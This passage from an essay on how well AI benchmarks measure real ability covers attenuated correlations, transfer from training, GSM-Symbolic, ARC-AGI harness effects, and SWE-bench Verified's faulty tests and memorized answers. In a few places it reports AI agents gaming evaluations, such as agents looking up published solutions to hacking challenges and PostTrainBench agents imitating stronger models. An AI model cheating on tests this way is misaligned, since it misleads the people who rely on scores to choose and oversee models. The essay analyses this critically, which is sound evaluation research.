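| Observed correlation | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Chance that the higher-scoring of two models is more useful | 63% | 73% |

The realistic test remains the better guide until its reliability falls below about 0.25, the point at which three-quarters of the variation in its scores would be error. Its makers can also reduce the noise by adding tasks. Doubling the number of tasks, at the same quality, would raise its reliability to 0.82 and its observed correlation to 0.73. Adding puzzles to the toy test cannot raise its correlation above 0.4.

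Researchers can't use the formula to excuse every bad result, though. They sometimes run it backwards, dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the reliability to estimate the true one. With an observed correlation of 0.3 and an estimated reliability of 0.10, the estimated true correlation is 0.95, but it falls to 0.6 if the reliability is really 0.25. *Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends making this correction only when the reliability of both measures is clearly above zero, and then using the top of each reliability's confidence interval, which keeps the correction small. Otherwise, researchers should report that the data can't support a correction.

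### Is 0.4 a fair guess?

The comparison depends heavily on the toy test's true correlation. If it were above about 0.68 instead of 0.4, the toy test would win.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, provide some evidence that it could be that high. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for different skills, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as two benchmarks for the same skill did, with the exception of summarization. If models that are better at one skill tend to be better at most others, a test of the wrong skill may still put models in roughly the right order.

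But the models in this study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a very large model beats a very small one at almost everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate this general ability from particular skills. Buyers usually choose between models of similar strength, where the agreement should be weaker. By the standard formula for a narrower range, a correlation of 0.8 across all models falls to about 0.4 among models whose scores have a third of the spread.

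The benchmarks were also all single-turn: the model gets one prompt and gives one answer. The study therefore can't show whether such benchmarks rank models in the same order as several hours of work with tools would. Some of the agreement also came from how the benchmarks were scored. When Desai and colleagues tried to predict how closely two benchmarks would agree, a shared scoring format counted for about twice as much as a shared skill. Skill at a format such as multiple choice is of little use in office work, where there is no list of answers to choose from.

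The study also found that BBQ, a social bias benchmark with simple grading, seems to measure something other than bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ were more similar to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks, and checking the answers more carefully would not change that.

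### What the effort produces

As the multitask model implies, the harm a benchmark does depends partly on how far work aimed at it also improves other skills.

Suppose a developer's ordinary work adds 1 point to a benchmark score, and work aimed at the benchmark adds another 3. A share t of those 3 points carries over to real tasks. The score always rises by 4, but the real gain is

1 + 3t

With a toy test where nothing carries over, t is 0 and the real gain is 1. With a realistic test where t is 0.6 (also an invented number), the real gain is 2.8. If the developer could have added a second point through ordinary work instead, work aimed at the benchmark is better for users only when t is above one-third.

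The ARC-AGI puzzles are an example of t close to zero. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained a network with less than 0.01% as many parameters as most language models to solve puzzles. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, beating large models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The design may be useful elsewhere, but this network can't write a letter or repair a program. Large general models soon did better. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 75.0% and 31.1%, though on a different set of the puzzles. A high score on these puzzles can therefore come from a very capable general model or from a network that can do nothing else.

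The best evidence that realistic practice carries over comes from programming. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a large open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, with reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-written tasks. Of these, 1,000 required changing a real codebase and 700 required completing a job using typed commands. Hidden checks graded each attempt, with partial credit for meeting some of the requirements but none if the model broke a feature that had worked before.

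They then tested the model on six benchmarks that shared no tasks with the training set:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Main difference from the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | Same format |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | Larger features to build |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | Unfamiliar harness |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Harder tasks, with internet access |
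| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | Harder tasks, with internet access |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | Jobs lasting hours, unfamiliar harness |

The overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the individual figures are rough. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, so a 20-point gain is four more tasks solved. Each new result comes from a single run. When the team reran the original model on DeepSWE, it scored 26.5% instead of the published 31.0%.

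Mehta and colleagues also read pairs of transcripts to find out what had changed. Before training, half of the failed DeepSWE runs passed at least 86% of the tests for the new feature. The model typically missed one requirement, tested only the cases its code already handled, broke something else or relied on an assumption it had not checked. It avoided these mistakes on the tasks it solved only after training. Avoiding them is useful in many kinds of work, which could explain why the gains carried over.

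The same research group had already trained a model on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and other office tools (*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, 2026). None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The model could not have learned the format of software benchmarks from these tasks, so the higher score is good evidence of wider improvement.

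Both results need independent confirmation, because Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, the company whose tasks they used. Their coding experiment also had no comparison group trained on toy exercises, so it shows that practice on realistic tasks can help with other realistic tasks, but not that it helps more than practice on artificial ones.

Some apparent transfer may also come from familiarity with the answer format. *SWE-RL* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on real software changes raised a model's score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, from 63.2% to 73.7% under strict marking, but only from 70.9% to 73.7% under lenient marking. Nearly three-quarters of the gain under strict marking therefore probably came from presenting answers properly.

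The training method also matters. In the same study, a copy of the model trained to imitate example solutions fell to 54.0% on MATH under strict marking. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) tested whether skills from SWE-bench-style training carried over to newer repairs and other programming languages, and left the search for stronger generalisation to future work. The value of t therefore depends partly on the developer, and a benchmark's maker can make useful practice more likely but can't guarantee it.

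### What would maximise the score?

Before releasing a benchmark, its maker can at least try a thought experiment from *What does your benchmark actually measure?* by Shashwat Goel, a researcher who blogs as shash42. Suppose someone trained a model on enough similar tasks to score 90%. What could that model do, and what would it still be unable to do?

A network could score well on ARC-AGI-1 and be able to solve coloured grids but nothing else. If a model scores well on a benchmark of real spreadsheet work with a sound grader, it can do a lot of spreadsheet work. That would be useful even if the benchmark's maker had hoped to measure office work in general.

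A task can look realistic and still reward a strategy that wouldn't work in the real setting. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours, one powerful processor and web access to train small language models to do better on chosen tests. Many people treat the score as a measure of how well AI can do AI research. Goel worked out that the most promising strategy is to find a stronger model whose written reasoning is available online and train the small model to imitate it. The two best agents at the time, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, did this in most of their runs. A laboratory trying to build the world's strongest model can't use this strategy, because it has no stronger model to imitate.

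Goel was responding to the common advice to make scores as low as possible when a benchmark is launched. Chen's *State of Benchmarks* quotes Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, who recommends looking for "benchmarks that would have systems achieving -200% at launch". He means questions so hard that models would still score zero after improving threefold. This delays saturation, when leading models all score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Press also warned about shortcuts, but Goel thinks readers overlook that warning because it comes among the additional guidelines at the end.

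Some ways of making a benchmark hard create a false impression of progress. Suppose a benchmark's developer tests a leading model on 1,000 tasks. The model solves 700, and the developer publishes only the 300 it failed. That model scores 0% on the published set. If every failure was bad luck, another model of the same ability would score about 70%. Failures are never pure luck, so the real jump would be smaller, but some of it would still come from how the tasks were selected, not from a better model. Bowman and Dahl (2021) made a related objection to language tests built to defeat current models, arguing that such tests guarantee low scores but obscure the abilities researchers want to measure.

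Realistic tasks can be difficult without this kind of selection. SWE-Marathon requires models to build complete software systems, some of which its makers estimate would take an expert up to 400 hours. A low score is some evidence that a model struggles with long projects, although the benchmark has too few tasks to measure that ability more than roughly.

### Faulty tasks and faulty constructs

Many faults in realistic tasks can be fixed. Bercovich, in *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, advises benchmark makers to read the transcripts of failed runs, since a run may fail because the task is hard or because its instructions, tests or environment need work. Terminal-Bench 4 is a repaired version of Terminal-Bench 3, with 8 of the original 74 tasks removed and 19 fixed. These repairs affected more than a third of the tasks but kept the same kind of work.

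Reading only the failed runs can uncover tests that reject good work, but it misses tests that accept bad work, because that work is recorded as a pass. Someone has to read the successful runs as well, which takes longer as the tasks get longer.

Toy benchmarks can also contain faults, though their small tasks are usually easier to check. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examines models' errors on simple benchmarks, many of which seemed saturated. On most of the original benchmarks, wrong labels or bad questions caused the majority of the errors. These faults had hidden a real weakness in the models. After the researchers removed them, almost every model still made some mistakes on almost every benchmark.

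Correcting a benchmark's answers doesn't make it measure the right ability. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 conference papers to see how carefully benchmark makers consider what they are measuring. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were for concepts that researchers disagree about. In 12.3% of the papers, all the tasks came from data that was easy to obtain, and in another 27.0% some did.

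Only 31.2% of the papers compared results with a more realistic setting, so most benchmarks lack even a loose published check on the true correlation in the attenuation formula. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers often can't judge the random error either. The review recorded what benchmark makers did, not how well the scores predicted anything, so it doesn't show that most benchmarks are invalid. Experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately.

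Raji, Bender and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that some constructs are too broad for any fixed set of tasks to measure. They compare general-purpose benchmarks to a museum, from a *Sesame Street* book, that is supposed to contain everything in the world. It has a room for carrots and a hall for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

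One of their examples is GLUE, a set of language tasks that its makers presented as an evaluation of general language understanding. The makers collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. This left eight or nine tasks, all in English. A model that does well on all of them has shown that it can handle several kinds of sentence classification. Nobody had worked out what skills make up language understanding and chosen tasks to cover them, so adding more tasks would not fill the gaps systematically.

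Raji and colleagues also criticise ImageNet, even though its photographs are real. Its categories came from a database of English words built for another purpose, and 45% of the images in one version came from the United States. Real material can still be a biased sample of the world. Samples of real work can also be skewed towards short tasks. Epoch AI reports that about 90% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

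Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for concrete tasks with a clear scope and context, such as speech recognition. This favours realistic tasks, as long as people don't claim more for the results than the tasks support. They still see a use for artificial tests, and the methods they suggest for investigating broader abilities include sets of specially designed questions.

A maker who claims that a benchmark measures something too broad can also narrow the claim. GLUE would be easier to defend as a test of English sentence classification than as a test of language understanding. The scores would then match the claim, but they would be no more useful to someone who wants to know how well a model understands language.

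Researchers keep using tests with narrow or doubtful constructs partly because they are easier and less expensive to run. Reiter, in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, says that many evaluations use HumanEval because SWE-bench is more complicated and expensive, even though he considers HumanEval less meaningful. The AI researcher Jason Wei warns that a test that takes too much work won't catch on, even if it is otherwise good. But he also says in *Successful language model evals* that researchers won't care deeply about a test without a meaningful task. He worked on a benchmark that included the task of closing parentheses correctly. This was hard for models, and larger models did better, but a good score didn't support any substantial conclusion about intelligence.

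### Flaws that help one model more than another

A flawed realistic benchmark is hardest to justify when its flaws affect some models more than others. Suppose model A can solve 60% of the tasks and model B can solve 55%. If faulty tests reject one in ten correct solutions from each model, their scores fall to 54% and 49.5%, and A still leads. Now suppose the tests are sound, but B looks up published solutions to some of the tasks it can't solve and gains 14 points. B then scores 69% to A's 60%, and a buyer who trusts the ranking chooses the weaker model.

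Adding more tasks of the same kind makes this worse. With 100 tasks, B's nine-point lead could be luck, and a careful buyer might ignore it. With 1,000 tasks, luck would almost never produce such a lead, so the buyer would be confident in the wrong answer. Repeating the test doesn't help either, because B will find the solutions again, and the benchmark can appear reliable while ranking the models in the wrong order.

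Tasks taken from past work are especially vulnerable to cheating because their solutions are often public. In Dreadnode's study of old hacking challenges, two models with the same score differed widely in how many tasks they passed without cheating.

Bean and colleagues point out that complicated instructions can also lower weaker models' scores more than stronger models', exaggerating the difference in the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. A harness designed around one developer's model can similarly favour that model.

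The invented figures from the buyer's two tests give a rough idea of how much unevenness is too much. With those figures, the toy test becomes the better guide once the realistic test's errors, of all kinds, have a standard deviation more than about 1.75 times that of the ability it measures. If models' abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, the limit for the errors is about 17 points. Among leading models, whose abilities might have a standard deviation of only 3, the limit is about 5. If one of four such models gained 14 points by looking up answers and the others gained nothing, that alone would give the errors a standard deviation of about 6, which is over the limit.

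This assumes that the true correlations stay at 0.8 and 0.4 in the smaller group, and that weak and strong models are equally likely to gain. If the weaker models gain more, as B did, the realistic test becomes misleading sooner.

A flawed realistic benchmark is therefore safer for ruling out poor models than for choosing between good ones. A 14-point advantage from lookup can account for the gap between scores of 69% and 60%, but not the gap between 75% and 30%. For choosing a coding model, Chen recommends using public benchmarks to rule out poor models and then trying out the rest.

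## What can artificial tasks show that realistic ones cannot?

When an agent fails a long task, you can't tell why from the score alone. The agent may have misread the request, forgotten an earlier decision, made an arithmetic mistake or run into a broken test. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives this uncertainty as a reason to keep reasoning tests. AI systems clearly still fail at some complete, practical tasks, and one possible cause is that they can't reason through the problems they meet.

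A short artificial test can check one possible cause of failure separately. At a staff offsite, Epoch's team laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and gave AI models the instruction manual. The models had to find the step in which each part was first used. The best model scored about 40%, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. If an AI assistant gave bad advice on assembling a wardrobe, its ability to match parts to steps in the manual would be a reasonable first thing to check.

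### Changing one thing at a time

The machine-learning researcher Grosse (2014), in *Which research results will generalize?*, made an early case for toy problems. He thought that results such as "algorithm A beats algorithm B" would probably not carry over to new situations, because data sets differ in size, noise and much else. He argued that knowledge of trade-offs does carry over, such as knowing that a certain training method reduces overfitting but makes learning less steady. Finding a trade-off takes many experiments that each vary one factor, and researchers can usually run that many only on small problems.

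While working on a system for detecting objects in photographs, he and a colleague replaced one component with another that solved the same mathematical problem, and performance collapsed. It took a week to trace this to a difference in when the two components stopped calculating. If such a small detail can matter this much, comparing two entire systems built by different people explains very little about why one performs better.

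The nine network designs in the ImageNot study ranked in the same order on two very different data sets, so Grosse may have been too pessimistic about rankings. But a ranking that holds across data sets still doesn't explain why one design is better.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem that shows how a controlled comparison works. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The researchers then added that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. This doesn't change the answer, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

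Comparing two versions of the same problem also makes the result more precise. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems without an irrelevant remark and 80 of 100 with one. If the two sets of problems were unrelated, the 10-point gap would have a standard error of 5 points and could be luck. With matched pairs, we can count only the problems where the outcome changed. If the model solved 12 only without the remark and 2 only with it, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time.

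Realistic material rarely comes in matched pairs, and it often mixes several skills. For example, filling in a missing word in ordinary text can depend far more on knowing facts about the world than on understanding language (Bowman and Dahl, 2021, *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*).

### Exact answers and new questions

A program can grade some artificial tasks with certainty. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) uses lists of logical conditions on true-or-false variables, and the model must decide whether any combination of values meets all the conditions. A model that says yes too often can get a misleadingly high score, so when it says yes, it must also supply a combination that works. A program then checks that combination against every condition. By contrast, the tests used to grade a software repair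 cover only the cases somebody thought of.

The generator can also vary the conditions that determine the answer separately from the irrelevant ones. Researchers can then find out whether a model fails because the reasoning is long or because there is too much irrelevant material.

Newly generated problems have no published solutions, so an agent can't look up the answers as agents did in the old hacking challenges. New problems also cost very little, which matters when models are already good, because small improvements take many questions to detect. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Having ten people label each of 500,000 questions would cost over $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions. With a generator and an automatic grader, the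 main cost is running the model.

Researchers can use the same control to imitate particular difficulties of real work. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a game in which an agent collects three pieces of a key and leaves through a door. The agent sees only a small part of the grid, and some of what it sees is wrong. Some of its moves fail, and conditions change during the game. Each difficulty has its own setting. With all of them switched on, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash won between 22% and 50% of their games, depending on the model and grid size. A fifth model, Qwen3, won almost none.

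The models' ranking changed with the size of the grid, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka take as a sign that different strategies suit different conditions. But each model played only 50 games at each size, so a success rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and much of the reordering could be luck. The experiments that varied one difficulty at a time made the best use of an artificial task, but they used only five games per setting and needed many more.

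### Names, numbers and kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* is the best-known attempt to test language models' reasoning in this way, and the argument about it shows how hard it is to change only one thing. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems.

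Most models scored lower than on the original 100 problems. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, though GPT-4o only fell from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding two more conditions to each problem lowered Phi-3.5-mini to 44.8% and GPT-4o to 88.0%. Adding irrelevant remarks, like the one about small kiwis, lowered GPT-4o further, to 63.1%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not genuinely reason and were imitating steps from their training data.

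ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* disputes much of this. Mirzadeh's team was struck that a model's scores on the 50 versions of the test could differ by 12 or 15 points, but some variation is inevitable if models make occasional arithmetic mistakes. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 problems have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart.

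The new numbers were also harder. One original problem involved 62 toys, but its template drew the total from a range of 100 to 500. ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. If the other templates were similar, the harder arithmetic could explain most of Phi-3.5-mini's drop. The post also analyzed each model separately and found that only 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the new problems, while one did significantly better.

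Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that extensive statistical testing would not add much to their main point. Their test had found significant drops for most models, but it ignored chance variation in the score on the original 100 problems. They accepted that the drops were not significant under their critics' assumptions.

In a fuller reanalysis, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the models and accounted for similarities between problems from the same template. It found a significant change in 8 models. It also confirmed that the new problems contained larger numbers, and allowing for this removed the effect in 4 of the 8. When the models wrote a short program to do the calculation, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference. The templates had therefore changed the difficulty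 of the arithmetic as well as the wording, although the experiment was meant to test reasoning.

The result with irrelevant remarks has held up much better. Every model did significantly worse on those problems, even by the critics' tests. This may not prove an inability to reason, because nearly every number in a school problem usually matters, and a person used to such problems might make the same mistake. A post in ICLR Blogposts suggests warning the models that some information may be irrelevant, which would help distinguish between the two explanations.

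Little evidence exists on how the best models of 2026 do on such tests. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used the same 100 problems to make 4,473 new ones, but the newest of the four models tested are from 2025. The stronger models handled rewording, spelling mistakes and layout changes well. When the problem came with conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore part of it, every model fell below 80% of its normal accuracy at some level of severity. All four also tended to calculate an answer to problems with an impossible premise instead of pointing out that the premise was impossible.

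In 2024, changing the names and numbers in questions barely lowered GPT-4o's score, so such changes probably have little effect on today's leading models. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly fails one GSM8K question, but people get that question wrong too, and such failures are becoming harder to find.

Randomly chosen versions of a problem can also miss a model's weak points. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches a template for the names and numbers most likely to make a particular model fail. It looks for versions where the model's written solution differs most from its own correct solutions to other versions. This search produced performance drops up to five times as large as random sampling did, though again in older models. The result is close to the model's worst performance, which is useful to know when even a rare mistake would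 be serious, but it is a poor estimate of how the model usually does.

### ARC-AGI and the limits of abstraction

François Chollet had a different reason for using artificial tasks when he introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, given what it already knows and how much it has practised. He argued that high skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program can beat every human player without being able to do anything else. Realistic tasks are badly suited to measuring learning efficiency, since an accountant's work, for example, depends on years of training as well as reasoning.

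The puzzles therefore need very little knowledge, and each is meant to require a rule that the test-taker has not practised. One such rule might be to keep only the largest of several coloured shapes and turn it red.

Although ARC-AGI-2 tests models on unfamiliar rules, scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, suspects that models had been trained on generated puzzles, which are as easy to produce for training as for testing. Nobody outside the AI laboratories can say how much of the gain came from such training and how much from better reasoning.

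The next version gave some evidence that the earlier gains were narrow. By the foundation's figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, when it came out in March 2026. People can solve every game in it. But this gap closed quickly too. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same day:

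| Harness | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every developer's model | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

OpenAI's features manage the model's context, the text it can see while it works. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing Astra with other models. It also says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI says in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3".

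Both scores are useful, as long as nobody compares Astra's 99.9% with Opus 5's 30%. The choice of harness changed the score by 37 points, even on games that a computer can grade exactly.

The two scores are also a controlled comparison, since the model and the benchmark stayed the same. They suggest that Astra could work out nearly all of the games, and that it lost most of its points under the standard harness because of how it kept track of what had happened. This explanation is likely but not certain, because OpenAI's features may have helped in other ways.

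Neither score shows how well Astra would do at office work. But in March, ARC-AGI-3 showed that leading models were very bad at something people could do without training. By September, it could no longer show this for Astra with OpenAI's features.

### Tests made from a model's mistakes

Artificial tasks are so easy to produce that a benchmark's maker can generate many and keep only the ones that current models fail. Bowman and Dahl's objection to tests built to defeat current models applies here. They add that a developer can climb the leaderboard of such a test with a model that makes different mistakes instead of fewer.

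Such a test also leaves out whatever the first model could already do, so a later model could lose some of those skills without its score falling.

This objection applies most directly to tests whose questions were individually filtered against a particular model. ARC-AGI-3 has some protection because people can solve all of its games, so the low scores at launch were not due to impossible games. But those scores still showed only where models were weak.

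Bowman and Dahl still see some use for such tests. They suggest using an ordinary benchmark for regular checks and holding occasional competitions to compare how hard it is to find valid questions that each model fails. The search program in *LPDS* could make this comparison if researchers searched equally hard for every model's failures.

### Choosing the instrument

The better kind of task depends on the question.

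| Question | Better kind of task | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does irrelevant information cause mistakes? | Artificial | The rest of the problem can stay the same |
| How often does a reliable model slip on easy problems? | Artificial | Rare mistakes take thousands of checked answers to count |
| Can a model work out an unfamiliar rule? | Artificial, while the test is new | Specialist knowledge doesn't help, but developers can soon generate practice material |
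| Which model will be more useful for a particular job? | Realistic | The job combines many skills in proportions that nobody knows |
| Can a model finish a project that takes days? | Realistic | Success at the separate steps doesn't show that it can combine them |

A developer needs both realistic and artificial tasks to find out why a model fails at a job. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 bookkeeping tasks, and the developer suspects from its transcripts that it often includes irrelevant figures in its calculations. The developer can test this by generating simple accounts with and without irrelevant figures. If accuracy is 95% without them and 70% with them, the suspicion was probably right, and the developer can train the model to ignore such figures. The developer then has to test the model on bookkeeping tasks again, because it can learn to ignore irrelevant figures in generated accounts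 and still be misled by them in a client's files.

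## What does the history of SWE-bench show about realistic benchmarks?

SWE-bench, the benchmark made from real software repairs, has had two widely used successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI recommended each and later withdrew its support. Researchers have checked both task by task, so we know in unusual detail what went wrong and roughly how much it changed the scores.

### From a bug report to a hidden test

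Open-source projects on GitHub keep a public list of issues, which are bug reports and requests from users. A programmer who resolves an issue submits a pull request, a set of changes that the project's maintainers can accept or refuse. The pull request often includes new tests as well as the fix.

SWE-bench makes a task by separating a code repair from its tests. In one case, a user of the mathematics library SymPy reported that a function called kernS crashed on the expression 2x/(x − 1). The model gets this report but not the test, which runs kernS on the same expression and checks the answer. Jimenez and colleagues ran each task's tests with and without the original repair to make sure that at least one test failed without it and passed with it. The median task has 51 further tests that check existing features.

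SWE-bench was a big step up from HumanEval's short functions, because the model has to find the fault and change existing code without breaking anything else. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program chose which files it saw. It solved only 4.8% when the researchers gave it exactly the files the original programmer had changed, so finding the right file was not the only difficulty.

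SWE-bench's tasks were real, but they came from a narrow sample of software. More than half of the 2,294 tasks came from two projects, the web framework Django (850) and SymPy (386) (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

Jimenez and colleagues also checked for leaked answers by comparing how well models did on repairs from before and after the start of 2023. Most models did about equally well on both, which the researchers found promising. But the models solved so few tasks from either period that the comparison could hardly have detected a leak.

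### How 1,699 problems became 500

By August 2024 the best systems solved 20% of SWE-bench. OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark in its risk assessments and suspected that some tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each task received ratings from three developers, on a scale from 0 to 3, for how vague the request was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed any task that received even one rating of 2 or 3.

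One task came from a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, who noticed that a function ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test requires the function to show a warning, with exact wording, that the setting is out of date. Programmers had agreed on that wording in a discussion that the model can't read.

The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague requests and 61.1% for unfair tests. After removing 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults, OpenAI made a set of 500 by keeping as many of the longest remaining tasks as possible and choosing the rest at random. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks that reviewers expected to take about the same time, so shorter tasks were not the only reason the new set was easier.

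OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, and rough arithmetic supports this. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks that survived, those tasks account for about 10.5 of its original 16 percentage points. The other 5.5 points must have come from the removed tasks, so GPT-4o solved about 8% of them, and they can't all have been impossible.

### Tests that demand the original repair

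SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

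They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests were too narrow because they required some detail of the original repair that a correct solution didn't need. In 26, the tests were too wide because they checked for features that weren't in the request. The other 7 had various faults.

OpenAI audited the tasks where it was most likely to find faults, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full set, still well above the earlier estimate of a 5 to 10% error rate given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The audit also left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably, so it would have missed most tests that were too easy to pass.

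One task with a narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of code, and a user asked for the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds. If the variable a had a type hint for text, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

Suppose a model adds this feature correctly and puts the new code in a function called read_type_hint. The hidden test file begins by loading a function called get_annotation, the name the original programmer chose. Python can't find that function, so it stops with an error before it runs any test in the file, and the model fails the task. The name get_annotation doesn't appear anywhere in the request. It was obvious to the programmer, who submitted the function and its tests together.

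A SymPy task has the opposite flaw. One pull request fixed three problems with a single function, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that one and then failed the tests for the other two.

### Passing from memory

A model could still pass the Pylint task if it had memorized the original repair from its training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required an option called edit_only that the request did not explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such an option around version 4.1.

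Narrow tests therefore lower scores and also distort comparisons between models. If two models are equally good at programming but only one has seen the repair, it can pass tests that the other has almost no chance of passing.

To find out how widespread such memorization was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models on every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the original repair and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to elicit details that the other model hadn't been given. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information the answer contained. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then read the strong examples that the company published.

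Some of the results are hard to explain without memorization. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the request and the repair, including line numbers, when GPT-5 gave it only a task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The published example from GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence, because a good programmer might write the same repair from the hint alone. The hint was that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and the repair is two lines that stop the function if the username or password is missing.

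Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that the opposite mistake can also happen, because a model that remembers a fix may write it differently and escape detection.

OpenAI's probe shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI published examples instead of a count, and the probe doesn't measure how many points this added to the models' scores. It also doesn't include tasks the models could not have seen, which would show how much they can guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study with such a comparison, in which models recalled file paths correctly up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% for files from outside it.

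Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the advantage by disguising the projects. They reworded the requests, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, for example. Four models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. The same disguises did not lower their scores on tasks from after the models' release, so they probably had not made the tasks harder in themselves.

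Some of the lost points reflect useful knowledge, since a programmer who knows Django finds things in it faster. But knowing Django won't help a model work on a company's private code.

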